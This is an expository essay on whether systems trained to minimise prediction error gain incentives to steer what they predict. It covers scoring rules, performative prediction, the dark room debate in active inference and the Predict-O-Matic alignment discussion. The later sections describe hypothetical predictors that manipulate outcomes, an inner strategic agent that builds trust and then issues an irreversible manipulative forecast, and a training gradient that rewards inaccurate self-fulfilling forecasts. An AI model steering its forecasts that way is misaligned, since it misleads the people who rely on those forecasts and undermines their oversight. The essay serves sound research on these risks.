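# Whether systems that minimise prediction error gain reasons to influence what they predict

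## How a predictor is scored and how its forecasts can change what happens

Prediction error is the measured gap between what a system forecast and what it then observed. Much of machine learning consists of reducing it. A training procedure shows a model some data, compares the model's forecast with what came next, and adjusts the model to shrink the gap. Language models learn from text this way, and many recommendation systems learn from clicks. Active inference, a theory in neuroscience, explains how living things perceive and behave by a similar principle.

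A weather forecast does not affect the weather, so the only way to reduce its error is to forecast better. Other forecasts can affect what they predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a content recommender whose designers measure how accurately it predicts what users will click. Its accuracy can rise because it predicts the users better, or because its recommendations change the users, or drive some of them away, until the remaining clicks are easier to predict. The second method is steering, which means influencing the outcome in a way that lowers one's own prediction error.

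Researchers in two fields have discussed this possibility. Critics of active inference ask why a creature that minimises surprise does not find a dark room and stay there. In machine learning, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it changes the distribution of the outcome it forecasts. Both discussions depend on how one measures error, a subject older than either.

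### Scores that reward honesty

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tried to solve a practical problem at the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters knew how their superiors would grade them, and often found it easier to work out which forecast would earn a good grade than what the weather would do. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to forecast anything other than what they believed.

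For a yes/no event, the modern form of Brier's score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

The other common choice is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, a quantity technically called surprise. With natural logarithms, the penalty for the 70% forecast is 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it does not, and the penalty for giving only a 1% chance to an event that then occurs is 4.6. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models is this same score.

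Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster minimises its expected loss only by reporting exactly what it believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the condition for a proper rule as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), where S(P, Q) is the expected loss from reporting P while believing Q. A strictly proper rule allows equality only when P and Q are the same.

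Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Suppose the loss were the absolute difference between p and y instead of its square. A forecaster who believes rain has a 60% chance and reports 60% has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Reporting 100% lowers the expected loss to 0.40, so this score rewards exaggeration.

Properness comes with the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person who asks for the forecast can influence the event. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, when he became the first to state the concept of properness clearly. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote the passage in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* and observe that most later work on scoring rules has taken the assumption for granted.

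### Entropy and divergence

To see what goes wrong without the assumption, it helps to split the expected loss in two. Let q be the true chance of the event. With chance q the forecaster loses (1 − p)², and with chance 1 − q the forecaster loses p². A line of algebra gives

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the divergence, the extra expected loss from forecasting p when the truth is q. It is zero when the forecast is right. The second term is the entropy, which does not depend on p and measures how unpredictable the outcome is even to a forecaster who knows its true probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel define both quantities for scoring rules in general. For the logarithmic score, they are the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Shannon entropy, respectively.

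Brier's worked example shows the split. He used ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of those ten occasions. His original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scores are twice the modern ones. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, which is twice 0.3 × 0.7. A constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.44, and the extra 0.02 is twice the square of the 0.1 error.

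The actual forecasts scored 0.19, far below 0.42, although nobody had influenced the weather. The forecasters achieved this because they could tell wet occasions from dry ones. If q means the true chance on each particular occasion, the flat 30% forecast was badly wrong on most of them, and the forecasters' skill removed that divergence. A falling error rate is therefore not enough by itself to show that a predictor is steering outcomes, since a predictor that has found better information will produce the same curve.

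Once q is fixed, though, better prediction can lower only the divergence, so the expected loss can't fall below the entropy, q(1 − q). Steering the event can lower that minimum. For an event with a 60% chance, the minimum is 0.24. If something pushes the chance up to 90%, it drops to 0.09, and at 99% it is about 0.01. Pushing the chance down to 10% or 1% works equally well, because the minimum depends only on how far q is from 50%.

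### Acting on the world and forecasting to it

A system can influence the outcome it predicts in two ways. The more obvious way is to take an action, separate from making the forecast, that changes what it will observe. Active inference includes such actions by design. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) lists acting on the environment, gathering more observations and revising beliefs as ways for an agent to reduce its prediction error.

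Economists have had the same worry about people. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, point out that a company which runs an internal betting market on whether a product will ship on time may be paying its staff to sabotage the product. Under the Brier score, an employee who has forecast a 60% chance of failure has an expected loss of 0.24. If the employee then makes failure certain, the loss falls to 0.16. An employee who forecasts failure with certainty and then causes it loses nothing. That forecast is perfectly accurate, so checking forecasts against outcomes would never expose the problem.

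The other route is through the forecast alone, which people read and respond to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace this idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern in their survey *Performative Prediction*, which shares its main title with the 2020 paper. Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described. Their modern example is a video platform that prominently displays a video because its model predicts that a visitor will like it, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

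This kind of influence often makes the forecast less accurate. When a navigation service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and it becomes congested. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes US school districts that forecast which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that staff can intervene and prove the forecast wrong. Both are cases of performative prediction, but neither is steering, because the effect raises the predictor's error.

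The difference between the routes matters for one proposal for making powerful AI safe: building an oracle, a system that only answers questions. This design is meant to stop the system from influencing events through separate actions, but it could still influence events through its forecasts, since people will presumably read them.

### Forecasts that remain true after people hear them

A response function f describes the second route. It gives f(p), the true chance of the event after forecast p is issued. A forecast p is accurate if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still correct after any effect it has on the event. Such a p is a fixed point of f.

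Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in the 1950s that at least one fixed point exists if f is continuous. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell Simon's argument as a pencil exercise. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting chance runs up the side, so the two are equal on the diagonal. The graph of f is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, and any such line must meet the diagonal.

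If the response jumps, there may be no such point. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and the measures always work. Every forecast is then wrong, because a forecast above one half guarantees few cases and any other forecast guarantees many.

There may also be several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and they choose a response function under which 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once published. Because of the entropy term, an accurate 60% has an expected Brier loss of 0.24, while an accurate 10% or 90% has a loss of 0.09. A predictor could therefore improve its score by choosing which honest forecast to make, and the score gives it no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a bank run to a 90% chance.

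A forecast can also be a fixed point without influencing the outcome. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* remarked that nobody would call "the sun will rise tomorrow" a self-fulfilling prophecy. That forecast is correct because f is flat, meaning that the chance of sunrise is the same whatever anyone announces.

### When an inaccurate forecast scores better

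Now suppose there is exactly one fixed point, so that the forecaster has no choice of honest answers. Take a local ballot measure and a widely read forecast of whether it will pass. A good forecast encourages supporters to turn out, and each extra ten points in the forecast adds four points to the true chance:

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6).

The only accurate forecast is 60%. Here is what different forecasts cost on average under the Brier score.

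| Forecast | True chance after the forecast | Divergence | Entropy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0.004 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.004 | 0.230 | 0.234 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.014 | 0.218 | 0.232 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.032 | 0.202 | 0.234 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.058 | 0.182 | 0.240 |

The honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.240. A forecast of 80% raises the true chance to 68%, so it is 12 points too high, but its expected loss is only 0.232. No other forecast has a lower expected loss, so this one is called "performatively optimal" in the literature. A forecast of 100% is 24 points too high and has the same expected loss as the honest forecast.

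The third and fourth columns show why. Moving slightly away from the fixed point adds almost nothing to the divergence, because the square of a small error is tiny, but it immediately lowers the entropy. The gain in this example is small, about 3% of the loss. But training procedures routinely pick up improvements of that size, and the people reading the forecast get a number that is wrong by twelve percentage points. The same happens under the logarithmic score, where the loss is 0.673 for the honest forecast and 0.667 for the 80% forecast.

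The score favours forecasts that make the outcome more predictable, whether they raise or lower its probability. If the fixed point were 40% and the response to the forecast were equally strong, the best-scoring forecast would be 20%. If the fixed point were 50%, the honest forecast would score best. Theorems about optimal forecasts are needed to establish how far this example generalises.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the same loss differently, into parts they call learning and steering. Learning means doing well on the present data. The published forecast and the chance are both 60% at present, and if the chance stayed there, switching to a forecast of 80% would raise the expected loss from 0.240 to 0.280. The switch is a mistake by that measure. Steering is the part that comes from the voters' response, which lowers the loss by 0.048, to 0.232. A training procedure might miss this reduction,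 because testing the 80% forecast against old results shows only the 0.280.

### An incentive can be present without being learned

The claim that a predictor "has an incentive" to steer what it predicts is therefore ambiguous. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three meanings, none of which requires the system to want anything. They call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed if the training method would teach the behaviour, at better-than-chance rates, to a system with enough capacity and experience. It is pursued if the trained system actually behaves that way.

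The incentive is present in the ballot example, since 0.232 is less than 0.240. A training method that compares candidate forecasts only against results recorded under the old 60% forecast will not reveal this incentive. A method that publishes each candidate forecast, waits for the vote and keeps the forecast that scored best can reveal it, if repeated over enough votes.

The recommender works the same way. If some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive away the rest. That incentive stays hidden if the algorithm never takes into account how its recommendations change the audience. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's data caused by its own outputs. They do not regard such a shift as bad in itself. A collision alarm that works well, for example, prevents the crashes it predicts.

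Different kinds of evidence on steering bear on different parts of this distinction. A proof that some inaccurate forecast scores best establishes that an incentive is present, but not whether any training method would find it. Experiments that change the training method while keeping the task fixed can show what reveals the incentive. Observing a finished system gives evidence about whether it pursues the incentive, but a negative result is hard to interpret. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system may fail to steer because its training hid the incentive, or because the system was too weak, had too little data or was unlucky, and these causes can look the same from the outside.

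## The dark room argument about creatures that minimise surprise

The most sweeping claim about systems that minimise prediction error is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living things survive by keeping their long-run surprise low. He and others built active inference on it. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues give the biological reasoning in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018). A human body works best at about 37 °C, and a reading of 29 °C or 41 °C would be both very surprising and dangerous. An animal that avoids surprising readings therefore avoids many causes of death.

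In this theory, creatures minimise surprise both by revising their beliefs and by steering events towards what they predict. The designers of a click predictor would probably treat such steering as a fault.

### Free energy as a ceiling on surprise

An animal cannot easily work out how surprising an observation is. The probability of the observation is a sum over everything that might have caused it, and there are usually far too many possible causes to add up. Active inference therefore has the animal minimise a substitute that it can compute, called variational free energy. Write o for the observation, z for its hidden cause, P for the animal's model of causes and observations together, and Q for its current guess about the cause. Then

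F = E_Q[ln Q(z) − ln P(o, z)],

where E_Q means the average over possible causes, weighted by the guess. By Bayes' rule this equals

F = KL[Q(z) ‖ P(z | o)] − ln P(o).

The last term is the surprise. The term before it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the animal's guess and the belief that exact reasoning would have produced. A KL divergence is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise, and the two are equal when the guess matches that belief.

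Bruineberg and colleagues mention a mouse that sees a sudden shadow, which might be a diving bird of prey. Suppose that, under the mouse's model, there is a 10% chance that a hawk is overhead, and a shadow is 80% likely if there is a hawk and 20% likely if there isn't. The overall chance of a shadow is then 26%, so seeing one carries a surprise of 1.35 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the mouse sees the shadow and still puts the chance of a hawk at 10%, its free energy is 1.47 nats. Raising its estimate to the correct 31% lowers free energy to 1.35 nats, and changing the estimate further can't lower it any more. To meet fewer surprising shadows, the mouse has to act, for example by staying under cover.

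### The objection and the first replies

If an animal seeks only to minimise surprise, it should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there until it dies. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, which they wrote as a three-way dialogue. Thornton speaks for information theory, Friston for physics and Clark for philosophy.

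Thornton argues that the theory faces a dilemma, because how surprising something is depends on how one interprets it. He imagines arriving at a football match and finding the players running around the edge of the pitch. He could stop being surprised by deciding that he was at an athletics meeting. If animals can interpret their sensations in any way at all, the theory fits whatever they do and is true by definition. If surprise instead depends only on how often each raw sensation has occurred, with no interpretation, the dark room really is the best place to be.

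Friston answers that under the free energy principle, surprise is always relative to a model. An animal minimises H(s | m), its average surprise given its own model m, rather than H(s), the entropy of the sensations alone, which a dark room would minimise. Most animals have evolved models under which a varied environment is likely, so they find a dark room surprising and leave. Some animals live in caves, and their models make caves unsurprising. Friston accepts that this is circular, since dark-room creatures can exist only where creatures can survive in dark rooms. He calls the tautology deliberate and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive.

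Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, also say the problem rests on a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". An animal can be born expecting not to starve or dehydrate, and staying in a dark room would violate that expectation. They add that explaining why animals avoid monotony does not explain why they seek novelty.

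### What the dark room costs under a fixed model and a learned one

The split between entropy and divergence, introduced above for forecasts, makes Friston's distinction exact. An animal's long-run surprise is the entropy of the observations it gets plus their divergence from what its model expects. A dark room reduces the entropy to zero, but it can raise the divergence by more than the entropy fell.

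A hypothetical creature can observe only daylight, dusk or darkness, and expects them with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The figures below are its average surprise, in nats per step, under three ways of life.

| Way of life | Entropy | Divergence from the model | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always darkness | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| The expected mixture | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always daylight | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

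Under a fixed model, the dark room produces four times as much surprise as the life the creature expects, so Friston's reply is correct on this point. The bottom row is awkward for him, though, because permanent daylight produces the least surprise. A creature that minimises surprise under a fixed model will bring about what it expects, but it does best by bringing about only the observation it expects most, which here means staying in a bright room.

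Schwartenbeck and colleagues avoid this result by having the creature minimise only the divergence column of the table, which measures how far a plan's likely outcomes are from the desired ones. The expected mixture then scores best, with a divergence of zero. Under this rule, the value of a plan is its expected utility plus the entropy of its outcomes, so variety makes a plan more valuable. They suggest that this is why people like more variety in chocolate bars than in cars, because the bars are all about equally good and variety therefore matters more. This may be a sensible theory of choice, but it rewards entropy, which minimising surprise penalises. Their conclusion that minimising surprise leads naturally to exploration therefore depends on replacing surprise with divergence.

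Friston's reply also depends on the model staying fixed. If the creature learns from what it sees, then after long enough in the dark it expects darkness, the divergence disappears, and its average surprise in the room falls to zero. Its average surprise in the varied life is still 0.75, because even a perfect model cannot remove entropy. A creature with a learned model is therefore least surprised in the dark room, or in any other place where nothing changes.

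How soon darkness becomes less surprising than the creature's old life depends on how firmly it held its first expectations. Suppose they carry the weight of 20 observations (14 of daylight, 5 of dusk and 1 of darkness), and it adds each new observation to the count. After 17 steps in the dark, it gives darkness a chance of 18 in 37. Its next dark step will carry 0.72 nats of surprise, slightly less than an average step of its old life. After a little over fifty steps, its total surprise in the dark is lower than its old life would have produced over the same period. If its first expectations carried the weight of 20,000 observations in the same proportions, a dark step would remain more surprising for about 16,000 steps.

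Bruineberg and colleagues describe the same scale in more general terms. At one end, an adaptable creature in a rigid environment learns what its environment is like, and at the other, a rigid creature in a pliable environment makes the environment conform to its expectations, a process biologists call niche construction. Their example is the track that people wear across the corner of a park, which then draws more people to take the shortcut. In their model, the strength of the prior beliefs on each side determines how much the creature and its environment each change.

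A recommender that its designers retrain each week on new clicks is near the adaptable end, because it has no lasting expectation about what people should click.

### Expected free energy and the value of information

Variational free energy scores an observation that a creature has already made. To choose between plans, it needs a score for observations it has not made yet, and active inference uses one called expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it for a plan π as

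G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))].

Here x is the hidden state of the world, and the averages are over what the creature predicts will happen under the plan. The distribution p̃ represents the creature's preferences by giving high probability to the observations it wants. The preference term is therefore the average surprise of the predicted observations under p̃. The information term is how much the creature expects those observations to change its beliefs about the world. This term is subtracted, so a plan scores better if the creature expects to learn more from it.

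Suppose food is equally likely to be in either of two places. A look that settles which one gains ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information, so the creature will look as long as doing so adds less than 0.69 nats to the preference term. Friston applies this idea to the dark room, saying that the first thing anyone would do on entering one is turn on the lights. Lundh (2026) quotes this remark in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of that name by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston.

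This gives the creature a reason to look around, but only until it has learned all it can about the room and the world outside. Unless the world outside keeps changing, only the preference term can then keep the creature from going back into the room.

There is also a dispute about whether the information term belongs in the theory at all. *From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* (2024) gives the usual argument for it. The only consistent belief for a system that minimises free energy is that it will go on doing so, and it should therefore expect to follow plans with low expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues reply that this argument does not establish which future quantity the system should minimise. They extend the ordinary formula to a future observation with as few changes as possible, and get what they call the free energy of the future:

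FEF(π) = −E[ln p̃(o | x)] + E[KL(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))].

The free energy of the future has the same information term as before, but with a plus sign, so a creature that minimised it would pursue its preferences while learning as little as possible. Like ordinary free energy, it is an upper bound on surprise, here the surprise the creature can expect relative to its preferences. Expected free energy usually lies below that surprise, so lowering it does not guarantee less surprise. Subtracting the information gain from the free energy of the future gives the expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore is "present by construction" and does not come from minimising free energy. They propose another objective, the divergence between the future a creature predicts and the future it wants, which does contain the information term.

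Newer results narrow the gap without closing it. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) proves that minimising ordinary variational free energy leads a creature to choose plans with low expected free energy, subject to a penalty for complexity, if its model includes two additional kinds of prior belief, one that encodes its preferences and one that inclines it to seek information. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) describes a prior of the second kind, which gives more weight to actions that lead to more uncertain states. The theorem shows that a creature that minimises free energy can be curious, but not that it must be, because the curiosity comes from the added priors. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) also cautions that researchers use several formulations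 of expected free energy and should not assume they are interchangeable.

### Whether the replies explain too little

In 2020 the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the argument against predictive processing, a broader family of theories on which the mind's core aim is to minimise prediction error. They objected mainly to how the theory's defenders explain why creatures don't stay in dark rooms.

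Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), begin with the obvious reply that a person in the room would get hungry and leave. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". So a creature that can learn what to expect has no reason to leave unless it dislikes something besides prediction error, such as the hunger itself.

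Sun and Firestone agree that Friston's reply explains why the creature would leave the room. If people predict that they will not linger in dark rooms, then lingering produces an error and leaving removes it. But this kind of explanation could fit any behaviour. By the same reasoning, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this to a dispute about behaviourism. B. F. Skinner claimed that reinforcement explains all behaviour, and when people did things that nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, he said that they were reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" no longer explained anything when it was used this way.

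A further puzzle is that a thirsty person who predicts that they are drinking can remove the mismatch either by finding water or by dropping the prediction, which is usually less work. This is the choice between a fixed and a learned model again, for a single prediction. People who go on hunger strike, fast for religious reasons or refuse unsafe water seem to do so by revising exactly these predictions, which makes it hard to claim that such predictions are impossible to revise.

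Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer the dark room argument in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) by saying that creatures need optimistic predictions, such as the expectation of adequate blood sugar even during a famine. Whether a mismatch leads to action or to a change of mind depends on precision, the confidence attached to a prediction. A hunger striker's ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than signals from the stomach. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths has a goal, but if she discovers that she isn't brilliant, she revises her view and is left with an ordinary belief. Van de Cruys and colleagues insist that their account is testable because, once somebody specifies an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-run error.

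That is a fair claim about testability, but the dispute is about the initial expectations. Sun and Firestone reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) that being optimistic means predicting what one wants, so the theory reintroduces desires under another name. They also imagine a "Homeostatic Room", with a drip and a thermostat to satisfy every bodily expectation, and doubt that anyone would stay there either.

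Pessimistic predictions are even harder to explain. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep watch, and an investor who expects a crash doesn't try to cause one. If predictions work as goals, both should try to make their fears come true, like the employee in the earlier example who forecasts that a product will be late and then sabotages it. Van de Cruys and colleagues could say that these predictions have the wrong sort of precision to drive action. They would then need a way to tell in advance which predictions will act as goals, and so far the best evidence is often the behaviour itself.

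*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge, Buckley and Tschantz, 2020) argues instead that a creature that wants little surprise over its whole life should explore now, because what it learns will help it to predict later. Minimising expected free energy formalises this, and the paper says that the information-seeking terms arise naturally from the mathematics rather than being added ad hoc. However, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley found in a separate analysis that year that such terms do not follow from extending free energy into the future. Seth and colleagues also concede that the approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They value the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable models, for example of eye movements.

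Sun and Firestone ask whether the long run means a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. They mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip and has little time left to benefit from better predictions. A simpler difficulty is that knowing the forest helps a creature predict only if it will live there, and a creature that can choose where to live may do better somewhere with almost nothing to know. In the three-observation example with a learned model, a longer horizon favours the dark room, because the high loss in the first few steps is spread over more steps.

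### Prior preferences as built-in goals

Sims (2017) explains in *The Problems with Prediction* that this debate keeps repeating itself because three different problems go by the same name. The negative problem is why creatures that minimise surprise do not avoid all stimulation. The positive problem is why they play, explore and take unusual opportunities. The triviality problem is whether anything in the theory could be false.

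Solving one of these problems tends to raise another. Measuring surprise against a model solves the negative problem, but it still implies that creatures want only what they are used to, which is the positive problem. Sims quotes the neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who ask whether somebody who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be so unexpected. A defender can answer that evolution gave her deeper expectations, which the ticket would fulfil. This solves the positive problem but raises the triviality problem, since one can always suppose another deep expectation. Sims also considers a mixed theory, in which minimising surprise explains some behaviour and a separate drive for reward explains the rest. This theory avoids these problems, but it no longer offers a single principle for everything the brain does.

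The negative problem seems to be solved. A creature does not need a dark room to keep surprise low relative to a fixed model, so versions of the objection that leave out the model fail. Lundh makes this reply to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who has recently repeated the objection in its simple form. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) also treats the simple form as easy to dismiss, but rejects the appeal to optimism, because a creature that expected darkness would be just as "optimistic" when it sat down in the dark.

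That criticism shows that the explanation lies in the prior preferences. In the three-observation example, the model's probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 act as utilities of −0.36, −1.39 and −3.00 for daylight, dusk and darkness. If we swap the numbers for daylight and darkness without changing the equations, the same creature walks into the dark room and stays. The principle of minimising surprise is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the prior preferences, which do the job that other theories give to goals.

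Proponents say much of this themselves. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write in their textbook, in a passage that Lundh quotes, that a creature's model must specify the conditions the creature prefers, not just mimic the world. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (2024) gives a special role to "first priors", which produce the actions that keep an organism going. The organism feels it when something violates these priors, and the predictions that follow from them carry extra precision. This account explains in more detail how built-in goals could operate, but it still requires the organism to have them.

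Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) observe in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that designers generally need to specify an active inference agent's preferences in advance, because the agent cannot usually learn what it should do, and that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to choose these preferences. The choice affected behaviour and learning even in their simulation of a nine-square grid. Agents with one strongly preferred square for each step all reached the final goal in every episode from the eighth onwards, but learned less about the grid. Agents that preferred only the final square made more mistakes but eventually found all six routes to it.

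In animals, the preferences plausibly come from natural selection. Creatures that stayed in the dark and starved left no descendants, so living animals have inherited expectations of food, warmth and light. But natural selection then explains why animals leave the room, and it would explain this equally well if they had ordinary desires and did not minimise surprise.

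## Arguments over how a system trained only to predict could start to steer

A machine-learning predictor usually has no inborn expectation of food, warmth or light. Its developers train it to forecast accurately, and it learns what to expect from its data. If it ever steers events, the cause must be how people trained it or use it. Much of the argument about this goes back to a short story.

### The Predict-O-Matic

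Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* in 2019. It is about a machine that answers questions about the future and a learning algorithm that keeps adjusting the machine to reduce its error. An intern, a mathematician, an engineer and an economist give conflicting explanations of what the machine will do. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes the main passages, which contain three claims that are easy to confuse.

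One argument is that the machine's forecasts will fulfil themselves. If it forecasts that stocks will rise, people buy and stocks rise. If several forecasts would each come true, as in the bank-run example, the intern argues that the machine must somehow choose between them. The mathematician is less sure, because an algorithm that only adjusts after each outcome might settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, but it might also cycle through forecasts forever.

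A stronger claim is that the machine will make the world more predictable. The story illustrates this with George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, which could come about without any malice because it is "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". Self-fulfilling forecasts require only that readers react to them, but this outcome also requires something that selects forecasts because their effects lead to low error.

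The last claim is about competition inside the machine. The economist compares the learning algorithm to a prediction market, where traders earn money by knowing things that others don't. A trader who can change events earns the most by causing something nobody expects. If a share that pays a dollar when an event happens costs 5 cents, buying it and causing the event earns 95 cents, whereas causing an event already priced at 95 cents earns only 5. Rewarding forecasters for beating each other therefore encourages them to cause surprises, while the Brier score alone encourages them to make events predictable. At the end of the story, the algorithm keeps a "large cluster of connections which thinks strategically" because it supplies useful information, and the cluster gives up a little accuracy to manipulate the machine's answers.

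### A predictor with no special knowledge of itself

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that a predictor has no special awareness of itself by default. Its picture of the world may include a box called the Predict-O-Matic, but it treats the box like any other object. To work out in detail what the box will output, the predictor would have to simulate the box simulating the box, and so on without end, so a practical system would make a rough guess instead. The predictor also can't use its own answer as evidence, because it has no answer until it finishes.

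Maxwell contrasts plain prediction with the work of a stock analyst who thinks Acme Corp is overvalued, then realises that saying so will make investors sell. The analyst searches for something to write that will still be true after people read it. Maxwell argues that plain prediction does not include this extra step. He offered $100 for a clear account of what could go wrong anyway.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, answered that training favours simple models. A network that must predict things that depend on its own output would waste capacity by storing a second description of how it makes predictions, so it will probably reuse the machinery it already has. Maxwell thought this showed only that the network could easily model itself. He seems right that more is needed to show that it would steer, because a system can know exactly what it is about to say without choosing it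 for its effects.

Vanessa Kosoy argues that a machine could start to steer without any self-knowledge. In her example, if the machine forecasts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it forecasts B, B always happens. The machine wrongly assumes that its forecasts change nothing. It estimates from past outcomes how often A and B occur, and picks its next forecast at random with those odds. If it forecasts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so its estimate for B rises and it forecasts B more often. Kosoy shows that it ends up forecasting B essentially always.

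The drift to B can take a very long time. If the machine gives every past round equal weight, halving its rate of A forecasts takes about 10³⁰ times as many rounds as it has already played. If it instead re-estimates the odds each time from a large batch of only the latest outcomes, halving takes 69 batches. If forecasting either outcome gave that outcome a 60% chance, the same machine would settle on an even split, where outcomes are hardest to predict, so the drift to B doesn't happen because B is easier to predict.

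Demski gave a more familiar case in the same discussion. Someone keeps asking the machine what they are going to do, and often does what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and the forecasts that work best as suggestions persist. The process arrives at a self-fulfilling forecast even though neither the person nor the machine is searching for one.

The prize went to the commenter Bunthut, who imagined a machine that starts with a rough belief that the box always makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The machine infers that the owner will protect the records only as well as the box's answer suggests is worthwhile, and that insecure records lead to more use of paper and paperclips. It therefore expects the box to give the lowest self-fulfilling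 probability, and announces that number because it would be correct once announced. The scenario is odd and depends on the machine starting with that belief, but it avoids the endless simulation.

In his follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepted that a predictor could make self-fulfilling forecasts without self-awareness. It might only need to believe that some other predictor is always right, and to keep revising its story about the future until that other predictor's forecast matches later events. Operators could produce a similar effect by asking the same question repeatedly, if the machine learns its previous answer each time.

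Kosoy also gave a more precise version of the strategic argument. If a learner considers a very large range of hypotheses, some of them may be agents with their own aims. Such an agent could forecast correctly until the learner relied on it, then issue one forecast designed to change the world irreversibly. This could happen even if steering were never rewarded, because the agent would use its accuracy to gain influence.

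Lukas Finnveden attributed much of the disagreement to different assumptions about training. Maxwell assumed a fixed dataset of situations and outcomes, which no forecast can change. Finnveden assumed a model that forecasts real events and is then scored against what happens, and he expected this to favour models that find self-fulfilling forecasts. Maxwell said this sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. The mathematics of training largely supports that distinction.

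### The part of the gradient that ordinary training omits

Most machine learning uses gradient descent. The software calculates how the loss would change if the model's output changed slightly, then adjusts the model in the direction that lowers the loss. For a forecast p and a response function f, the expected Brier loss is

L(p) = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

If the software takes the outcome as given, the gradient is

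2(p − f(p)),

which is zero exactly when the forecast is accurate. If it also counts the forecast's effect on the outcome, the gradient is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is how strongly the true chance responds to a small change in the forecast.

In the ballot example, each extra ten points in the forecast added four points to the true chance, so f′ is 0.4. At the honest forecast of 60%, the accuracy term is zero and the steering term is 0.4 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.08, so raising the forecast from there lowers the loss. At 80%, the accuracy term is 0.24 and the steering term is −0.24. They cancel, which is why 80% scored best.

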